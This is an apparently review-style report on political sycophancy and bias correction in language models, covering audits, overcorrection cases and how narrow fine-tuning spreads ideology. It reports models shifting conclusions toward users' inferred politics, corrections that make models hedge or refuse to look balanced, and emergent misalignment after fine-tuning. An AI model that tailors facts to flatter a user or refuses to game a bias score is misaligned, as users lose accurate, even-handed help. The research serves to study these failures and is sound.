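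Ratings are probably not the whole cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished products, on factual multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models moved towards that answer, and they moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not drop a correct answer after the user objected, but every post-trained model did. Better ratings might therefore teach a model to stand by its answers without removing its deference to what a user says at the start. The models were small and the questions factual, so the same division may not hold for politics.

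### An experiment that changed only the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured how much models' political answers change when only the asker's stated identity differs. They used three questionnaires: the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, an opinion survey with separate results for Democrats and Republicans. They collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

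The pair first asked every question with no introduction, and all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, adding one sentence about the asker before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. For each survey question, they calculated whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

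| Stated identity of the asker | Share of the 500 questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None (default) | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's default |

The conservative sentence had the largest effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which ended at 14% to 15%. It also moved all six models to the right on the Political Compass, and all but GPT-4o crossed the midpoint.

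The progressive sentence had a much smaller effect, but much of the difference arises because the models had less room to move left. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 74% of questions can rise by only 26 points. The progressive sentence moved the models 10 to 17 of the 23 to 30 points available, or roughly half, while the conservative one moved them 28 to 62 of the 70 to 77 available, or roughly 40% to 80%. Törnberg and Schimmel's headline figure, that the rightward shift was eight times as large, makes the gap look wider. It comes from a finer measure of distance, on which the leftward shift was so small that it disappeared when they averaged four runs.

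They also considered whether post-training had taught models to resist conservative cues, but rejected this because the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same endpoint.

### Is the default lean also sycophancy?

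Törnberg and Schimmel make the more ambitious claim that part of the default lean is itself an adaptation to an imagined asker. To test this, they asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models named the option Democrats favoured 75% of the time and the one Republicans favoured 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

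Other results in the same paper make this explanation less convincing. The models placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost in the middle. A model might also say the asker wants the Democratic option because it rates that option as the best answer. And when the prompt introduced the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey, answers moved right only about 7% as far as they did for a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have made more difference.

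Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under default prompts is real and that they have not shown it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They also accept that obedience probably contributes to the shifts, since a model can treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Their evidence is much stronger for the narrower conclusion that one sentence about the asker can reverse the lean.

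### What correcting the default would do

Suppose a developer measures only the default and wants to bring it to 50%, so that the model is closer to each party equally often. Take an invented model near the middle of each range in the experiment, with a default of 74%. The simplest assumption is that the correction subtracts 24 percentage points for every asker. Another is that it divides the odds of a Democratic-leaning answer by 2.85 for every asker, so that no share can fall below zero.

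| Asker | Before | After subtracting 24 points | After dividing the odds by 2.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| Conservative Republican | 29% | 5% | 13% |
| Progressive Democrat | 89% | 65% | 74% |

Under either assumption, a standard test would now rate the model as balanced. Conservatives, who already received mostly Republican-leaning answers, would receive almost only those, while progressives would still receive mostly Democratic-leaning ones. The gap between the two groups would still be about 60 points.

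Real tuning follows neither rule. A fixed subtraction is impossible for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, because taking off the 20 or more points needed to centre their defaults would push their scores for conservative askers below zero. How fine-tuning changes an answer depends on the training examples and on what the model had already learned. If no example mentions the user's politics, the default might move to 50% while the other two figures stay at 29% and 89%. If the examples give users from both parties the same answer, the gap might shrink. Tuning could also change answers on taxes a lot without changing those on abortion. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the test with different askers and topics.

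### Cues in ordinary conversation

Few people state their party before asking a question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested assistants with scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The 7,500 conversations covered systems from six developers and five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

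Every system adapted to the user's taste in pizza, but the systems differed widely from one another on abortion. OpenAI's GPT mirrored the views of every type of user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any of them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude almost never took a position except with strongly conservative users, with whom it did so 35% of the time, without adopting their views. A test that discarded refusals would miss most of that difference.

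Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. All six adapted their answers about pizza to the person asking, so their consistency on other topics probably reflects choices that developers made in training or in instructions to the model. Those choices can change between releases. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

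### What memory did before the midterms

A chatbot can also tailor its answers to what a user said weeks earlier. ChatGPT's memory feature does this with past conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the feature's effect in its audit of 160 users before the November 2026 midterms.

The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions through their own accounts about Senate candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. Each question went in four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican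 side) without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers then calculated:

memory effect = average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers with the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. Both outright recommendations among the 576 voting-advice answers came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. The Center for Information Technology Policy noted that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. All these results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the figures may change as they refine the data and methods.

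An answer that moves towards the user's party can become more balanced or less so. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 without memory. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

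These average effects are much smaller than those of a stated identity, though the two studies used different scales and can only be compared roughly. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by a little over 1% of the judges' scale. The sentence about a conservative Republican moved GPT-4o by about 15% of the Political Compass scale, and GPT-5 by nearly 40%.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Many users may never have told ChatGPT anything political, and their results would pull the average down. Princeton's questions were open and often factual, while the questionnaires forced a choice between opinions. The models also differed, and ChatGPT has its own system prompt, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel used none. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may also have been partly personalised.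 The questionnaire experiment is better evidence of how much a model's answers can change, while the audit is better evidence of how much ChatGPT's answers typically changed for real users.

### Adapting the tone or the substance

Some adaptation is reasonable. A model can explain a carbon tax to a farmer through diesel prices and to an economist through market incentives, while making the same claims to both. A model is much harder to defend if it changes its conclusions, its confidence in a fact or the sources it recommends because of the user's politics.

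Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found that models' conclusions changed with the user's stated ideology. They use "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stance towards the position that the user or the wording signals. They gave models short biographies of the user along with questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. In the eight models with usable results, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference once the biography stated an ideology.

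Users can also signal their politics through vocabulary. In a separate test on ten models, the team replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" and changed nothing else in the question. This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. Part of this may be a reasonable response to the wording, because loaded terms can imply claims.

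A model's reaction to a user's identity does not predict its reaction to the user's opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models commented on invented news items with evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. Some prompts described the user as a political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", some stated an opinion in the first person, and some did both. AI judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

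| Model | Gap between right-wing and left-wing identities | Gap between right-wing and left-wing opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Kimi's answers moved toward the user's political identity but away from the user's stated opinions. When a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. Kimi would appear fairly robust on a sycophancy test that used only opinions. When prompts included both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts.

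Shifts caused by identity were also harder to spot. The judges found that 9% of answers left out one side's facts when the model knew nothing about the user. That share rose to 28% after a stated opinion, but only to 20% after an identity label alone. So an answer's conclusion can shift while its tone stays balanced. These shifts may be larger or smaller in ordinary use, because the instructions asked for an opinion and told the model it was writing for a user with that background.

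*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with five political outlooks in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. It reports that the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts and recommended different news sources depending on the user's apparent ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view. The simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over, so these conversations resemble arguments more than requests for information.

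The case for some adaptation is that people ask for it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. A Texan who cares most about the cost of living would find an answer about that more useful than one that weighed every issue equally. Adapting to a stated priority also leaves users in control, since they can see what they asked for and change it.

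That argument does not cover politics inferred from old conversations. In Princeton's voting-advice questions, the user's priority was the same with memory on and off, so that priority cannot explain the change in slant. Users may not know that a chatbot has drawn conclusions about them, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out, in which case they cannot allow for it. A Democrat and a Republican who both ask which candidate would do more about drug costs should get the same facts, even if the model explains them differently. There is little sign that users would mind, since people in the study by Stray and colleagues approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that took their own side.

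## How correcting one bias produces another

Overcorrection occurs when a change meant to remove one bias produces the opposite bias or a different one. A model that used to favour Democrats may start to favour Republicans, or it may lose its lean only because it has stopped answering political questions. The test that revealed the original bias can easily miss the new one.

Correcting one bias can produce another in several ways. A developer may apply a sensible correction to cases where it doesn't belong. Training may bring a model's average lean to zero only because its errors on different issues cancel out. The training score may reward hedging or refusal as if either were balance. And if most complaints come from one side, a developer who acts on complaints will mostly fix the errors that bother that side.

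### The Gemini images of February 2024

The best-known case began with pictures rather than political answers, but it soon became a political dispute. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the failings of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted it to work well for users all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want people of only one ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people.

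The tuning failed in two ways. It didn't allow for prompts where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and Gizmodo (2024) describes the resulting images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused some harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Users complained that it would not produce images of white people. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group. He wrote that the two faults had led the model to "overcompensate in some cases, and be over-conservative in others".

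Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, 2024, about three weeks after the launch. By then, critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Google began restoring it in late August with a newer image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers.

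Showing people of different ethnicities was reasonable when the prompt left ethnicity open, but not when the historical setting or the user's request determined it. Google could have tested hundreds of prompts about football players and dog walkers without noticing the problem, because the correction worked on those. It needed to test prompts on which the correction should have had no effect. The same problem occurs in politics when a model that has learned to present both sides of the debate over a carbon tax also presents two sides on whether the climate is warming.

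### Opposite errors that cancel

Suppose a test scores a model's lean on each issue from −1 (entirely left) to +1 (entirely right), with 0 for no lean. A model scores +0.3 on taxes, +0.3 on immigration, −0.3 on abortion and −0.3 on energy. Its average is zero, although none of its answers is neutral.

A developer can create such a model by correcting the average. In the invented example below, the model starts with a strong left lean on two issues and none on the other two. Its average lean is −0.3, so the developer shifts the model 0.3 to the right on every issue.

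| Issue | Before | After correcting the average | After correcting each issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Immigration | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Average lean | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of lean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last two rows correspond to two penalties that a developer could use in training. If *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the leans on *n* issues, they are:

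penalty on the average = |*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ| / *n*

penalty on size = (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*b*ₙ|) / *n*

The penalty on the average falls from 0.3 to zero, even though the correction has given the model a right lean on taxes and immigration, where it had none. The penalty on size stays at 0.3, because the improvement on two issues equals the damage on the other two. A common variant squares each lean before averaging, which gives large leans more weight. This penalty would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, so a developer who used it would report that the correction had halved the bias.

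The two penalties also affect helpfulness differently. Under a penalty on the average lean, the model can keep giving clear but slanted answers, as long as the slants cancel out. A penalty on the size of each lean applies to every answer, but the model can reduce it most easily by saying very little, since a refusal has no lean. If refusals count as zero, a model with a lean of 0.3 on every issue can halve its penalty by refusing half the questions. A penalty on size therefore needs a separate reward for answering well and an exception for settled facts, where an answer halfway between the parties would be false balance.

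Opposite leans can also cancel out within one issue if the model adapts to the user, so the developer has to measure the size of the lean for each kind of user before averaging.

AI models lean in different directions on different issues. A 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues, cited by Barmettler, found that models gave left-leaning answers on the environment and welfare but right-leaning ones on law and order. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played scenarios. Grok's average was only 7.8 points to the right of the midpoint, on a scale with 100 points on each side, but its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models.

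*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), a study of political bias in several languages, measures success as the absolute size of the bias before correction minus its absolute size afterwards. This partly guards against overcorrection. A model that went from −0.3 to +0.3 would get no credit, but one that went from −0.6 to +0.4 would count as improved by 0.2, even though it now leaned the other way. Reporting the direction of the bias as well as its size would reveal the reversal.

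### When the score rewards saying less

A fall in a bias score may mean only that the model answers less often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this in BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes about matters such as age, race and religion. Each BBQ question offers two people or groups and an "unknown" option. When the accompanying text does not reveal the answer, "unknown" is correct, and the bias score works out as:

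bias score = share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

Here "answered" means that the model chose one of the people instead of "unknown". If it does so 90% of the time, and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If a correction makes it answer only 45% of the time, its score halves to 0.18, even though 70% of its answers still fit the stereotype.

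Answering less often is right only when a question's text does not reveal the answer. Li and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes from the model Qwen2.5-7B by changing its internal activity, a method described below. The bias score fell in all 11 categories of question. But on 1,500 questions whose text gave the answer, the model switched to "unknown" 20.8% of the time. Its accuracy on such questions about religion fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

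The team describes this setting as a stress test. The fall in the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in score in only 17% of the 99 combinations of model and settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correction reduced the preference for stereotypes with little effect on the answer rate. So a lower score may reflect a real improvement, but nobody can tell without also checking the answer rate.

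Correcting a model's political bias can make it hedge. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), by Phan, Kim and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, tested models on 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Each model was asked how good or bad each subject was, and was scored on whether it framed the two subjects in the same way and on how helpful its answers were. A model that hedges about everything scores well on framing and badly on helpfulness. A model that enthusiastically argues whatever the prompt suggests tends to do the opposite, because its language is often harsher about one side than the other. The paper reports that training only for consistent framing pushes a model into hedging, and training only for helpfulness pushes it into arguing whatever the prompt suggests.

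To solve this, they trained the model for both balance and helpfulness. On about half of the training prompts, which just asked the model to describe a political topic, a judge model scored the response on each quality, and the training multiplied the two scores.

| Answer | Points for balance | Points for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantial | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantial | 2 | 3 | 6 |
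| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantial | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but unusable | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The reward was highest for a balanced answer and fell equally with slant in either direction, so the model gained nothing by moving from a left slant to an equal right slant. An evasive answer received a third of the reward of a good balanced one. For the other half of the prompts, which called for a judgement of how good or bad something was, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

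This method still depends on how the judge measures balance. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left slant and one with a hidden right slant, and the judge placed the trained model's answer between them. If the left-slanted examples were milder than the right-slanted ones, the midpoint would be to the right of centre, and the training would push the model there. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a lopsided pair would pass its slant on to the model. They checked that the two answers in each pair were clearly different, and ruled out GPT-5.5 as the writer because the answers in more than half of its pairs were hard to tell apart. This check does not establish that the two answers are equally far from the centre.

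### Complaints from one side

Developers also learn about bias from complaints, but the people who complain are not a random sample of users. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that are unfair to conservatives and 100 that are unfair to liberals. Conservatives report 80 of the answers unfair to them, and liberals report 20. If the developer fixes every reported answer, 20 answers unfair to conservatives and 80 unfair to liberals remain. Each fix was justified, but together they made a balanced set of errors unbalanced.

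More complaints from one side can also reflect a real lean in the model, as with the largely correct criticism of Gemini's images. A developer cannot tell from the number of complaints alone whether the model is biased or one group complains more. To find out, it would have to collect ratings from people on both sides who had not chosen to complain, as Stray and colleagues did for their study of approval. The risk of introducing a new bias is greatest when a developer responds quickly to a public controversy, and xAI's attempt to make Grok less "politically correct" in July 2025 ended in antisemitic posts.

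### Llama 4's retuning

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had tried to reduce the model's political lean. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) states that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and attributes this to the text available on the internet. Meta wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues, answer more political questions and not judge users' views.

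Meta reported that Llama 4 refused below 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Cases where the model refused one side's request but not the other's were below 1%. Llama 4 also gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Meta did not publish the questions with these figures or explain how it had scored an answer's lean. It also didn't say how many of the remaining slanted answers favoured each side, which would have revealed an overcorrection.

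Meta made the change while conservatives were still accusing it of suppressing their views on its social networks, Gizmodo noted. According to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), experts saw the retuning more as an effort to satisfy critics of "woke" AI than as a pursuit of neutrality. Axios also reported that an earlier Llama had already given the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models in one comparison. These are reasons to check for overcorrection, but Meta's motive doesn't determine how the change affected the model.

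Outside tests still placed Llama 4 on the left. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had models write essays on the statements of the Political Compass and used a grader model to rate each essay's position. On the economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, had a default position of −6.4, further left than Llama 3.1 70B at −4.6. When told to argue as people with various extreme views, Scout also took a much wider range of positions, covering 50.6% of the compass compared with 14.8% for the older model. Newer models from several other developers had changed in the same two ways, so Meta's retuning may not have caused either change.

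Törnberg and Schimmel tested the larger model, Maverick, with the same quiz in a multiple-choice format. On their scale from −2 to 2, Maverick scored −0.42, while the five other companies' models scored between −1.10 and −1.23. This fits Meta's claim of a weaker lean better than the Scout result, but it compares Maverick with competitors' models rather than an earlier Llama. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, liberals still liked Maverick's default answers more than conservatives did.

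The strongest suggestion of a new problem came from GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group. Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025) reports that in GLAAD's tests Llama 4 listed conversion therapy among the approaches that "some individuals explore" and named providers. Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and major medical organisations reject it as ineffective and harmful. The answer also included a note that the practice was controversial. This could be an example of false balance caused by the retuning, but GLAAD's tests were anecdotal, and finding out whether the retuning was responsible would require putting the same questions to Llama 3.3.

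These tests show uneven quality in Llama 4's political answers. The model argued for a wider range of views than an older Llama and leaned less than its competitors on one test, but it had the lowest even-handedness score of the six models in Anthropic's 2025 comparison. None of the tests found a right lean in its default answers, so they don't show that Meta overcorrected it.

### What different corrections cost

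The quickest correction is a system prompt. To measure its effect, Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chatbot. They compared the results with those of their training method on a much smaller open model, Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% |
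| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The system prompt increased consistency about as much as it reduced helpfulness. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful. This fits Westwood and colleagues' finding that telling models to be neutral made them use more ambivalent words.

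Part of the loss depends on what counts as helpful. The test penalised hedging even when a user asked how bad socialism is, though many developers would want some counterarguments in that answer. Without the system prompt, Claude scored about 90% for helpfulness when asked to argue a position, but only 39% when asked simply to say how good or bad something was. It seems to have read the plainer wording as a question about the truth, which is reasonable.

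Training for both qualities improved both, without an obvious swing to the right. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, still left of centre, on an axis of policy preferences where a simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and a simulated Donald Trump +9.7. The helpfulness score is an average over all answers, so it cannot by itself show whether the two sides got equal help. But the team also ran Anthropic's paired prompts, on which Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

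These are the most encouraging results for any of the methods, but they don't prove that training is better than prompting, because the two were tested on different models. The scores also came from a grader model, GPT-5.5. When other models did the grading, the trained Qwen still came first, but its score for consistent framing varied from 45% to 62%.

Training on slanted examples can also make a model less even-handed, even when the examples slant in both directions. In an August experiment reported in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political answers written from two progressive and two conservative viewpoints. When the answers had no labels identifying their viewpoints, the training lowered the model's score for even-handedness on matched requests from 82.0% to 49.8%.

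The team then repeated the training with a label on each prompt that named the viewpoint of the answer. They wanted the model to connect the slant with the label instead of learning it as the normal way to answer. When they tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training, even-handedness was 64.8%, 15 points higher than without labels. Randomly shuffled labels gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from what the labels meant and not just from the extra text.

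Labelling therefore prevented less than half of the damage. It helps a developer who has only slanted data, but it does not justify training on such data when a fairer model is already available. The trained model's only advantage over the untouched one was that refusals fell from 8.7% to 0.5%. The study was small, and the grader may have favoured the trained model because it came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers.

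A more experimental method changes a model's internal activity while it is answering. Researchers record this activity as a long list of numbers, both when the model shows a bias and when it doesn't, and average each set of recordings. The difference between the two averages is a "direction" for the bias, and the researchers subtract some amount of it from the activity each time the model runs. This requires no retraining, and the amount is easy to adjust.

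*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. The team studied sycophancy and similar errors, where a misleading hint in the prompt changes an answer that the model would otherwise get right. Across five models, subtracting the direction for each bias corrected 7% to 20% of these errors. On the same questions without the hint, accuracy was 94% to 98%, compared with 99% when the team subtracted a random direction of the same strength.

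If a bias is uncommon, correcting it can spoil more answers than it repairs, even when accuracy on other questions falls by only a few points. If 100 of 1,000 questions that a model can answer contain a hint that misleads it, the correction would repair 7 to 20 of those 100 answers but spoil 18 to 54 of the other 900. The developer would do better to apply the correction only when a prompt contains such a hint, and Gupta and colleagues suggest a version that does this. Political leans may behave differently from sycophancy, but the same calculation applies to any correction that runs on every question.

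Li and colleagues compared removing the stereotype direction with using a system prompt on Qwen2.5-7B. On BBQ's questions about age, 51.5% of the model's answers originally fit the stereotype. A one-line instruction reduced this to 46.1%, whereas removing the direction raised it to 55.2%. Both methods also made the model choose "unknown" more often. The problem was partly the choice of direction. When the team instead calculated which internal changes would affect the choice between the two groups and based the correction on those, it barely changed how often the model answered and slightly improved accuracy on questions with a clear answer.

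The strength of a correction also matters, because too strong a correction can replace one distortion with a much larger one. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a model that predicted how people in a 2020 US election survey would vote. The researchers steered it along a direction based on the difference between White voters and Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Before steering, the model predicted that 58% of a sample of 200 people would vote Democratic. At strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the figure rose to 65%, 73%, 99% and 100%. The stronger settings also made the model's text less fluent. The researchers chose a strength of 1 because they had limited the change in the Democratic share to 10 points.

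Zero may also be the wrong target for an internal measure of political lean. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a classifier applied to a post-trained model's internal activity placed almost all of it slightly on the Republican side, yet the model's written answers were balanced. A developer who pushed the internal score to zero might have tilted those answers to the left.

The surest way to detect an overcorrection is to look for the opposite error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models from changing African American English into standard English. The researchers also checked for exaggerated dialect, which they found in 5.1% of comparisons for the corrected models and 35.2% for the uncorrected ones. A developer who reduces a model's left lean could likewise count the answers that now lean right, the refusals, and the factual answers that have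 become less accurate.

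## How narrow training data shifts a model's wider politics

Developers often try to fix a model's answers on one subject by fine-tuning it on new examples about that subject. This can also change the model's answers on subjects the examples never mention. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) calls this spread of a political stance "ideological generalisation".

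Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that training models on partisan answers about one topic moved their answers on most other topics in the same direction. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to 1,000 answers from one side of one topic. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. A hundred examples were enough to shift Llama-2 on some topics, and so were 1,000 partisan examples mixed into 52,000 general ones. The test prompt asked the models to answer from a distinct political perspective, which probably made the shifts look larger than they would in ordinary conversation.

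### Why one subject might affect others

According to the leading hypothesis, the model infers what sort of person would write the training examples and then answers other questions as that person would. In American text, people who want lower taxes on capital also tend to oppose strict environmental rules, and a model can learn this link in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 200 answers about tax that sound like a free-market economist may therefore make the model answer like that economist on every subject. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest asking what sort of character would give each training answer, and predict that training will make the model's answers more like that character's. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains.

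Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was linked to toxic characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to such patterns and found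 recurring stories about villains and domination.

But the persona explanation is disputed even for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Training examples written as computer code also produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice, which is odd if the model has switched to a new character altogether.

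*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Erosion might explain why a model becomes less careful, but it cannot easily explain why left-leaning data moves a model left and right-leaning data moves it right.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about politics. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on one political topic at a time and looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity differed between the left-trained and right-trained versions regardless of topic. When they copied these neurons' activity from a right-trained model into the original, its answers moved right on all the topics. Different topics therefore share some neurons, which fits the persona hypothesis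 but would also fit a simple link among left-leaning positions and among right-leaning ones. Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20% on average, so most of it probably has other causes.

### The economics experiment

Graham and colleagues tested whether harmless-looking data could have the same effect. They wrote 200 technical economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the best tax base, Claude warned in the right-leaning answer that taxes on capital discourage investment, noted in the left-leaning one that capital income is concentrated among the rich, and weighed efficiency against fairness in the balanced one. The researchers told it to use dry academic prose and to avoid partisan slogans and any mention of parties or politicians. All three sets passed OpenAI's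 moderation checks, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each.

They then asked the original and fine-tuned models about other subjects. A grader model, also GPT-4.1, scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a prompt *p*, the ideological shift is:

shift(*p*) = average score of the fine-tuned model's answers to *p* − average score of the original model's answers to *p*

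A negative shift is a move to the right. The team averaged the shifts over all prompts in each category and defined "breadth" as the range of categories whose average clearly differed from zero.

| Category | Original score | Shift, right-leaning data | Shift, left-leaning data | Shift, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.65 | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | 0.63 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
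| Education | 0.59 | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health | 0.58 | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | 0.54 | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
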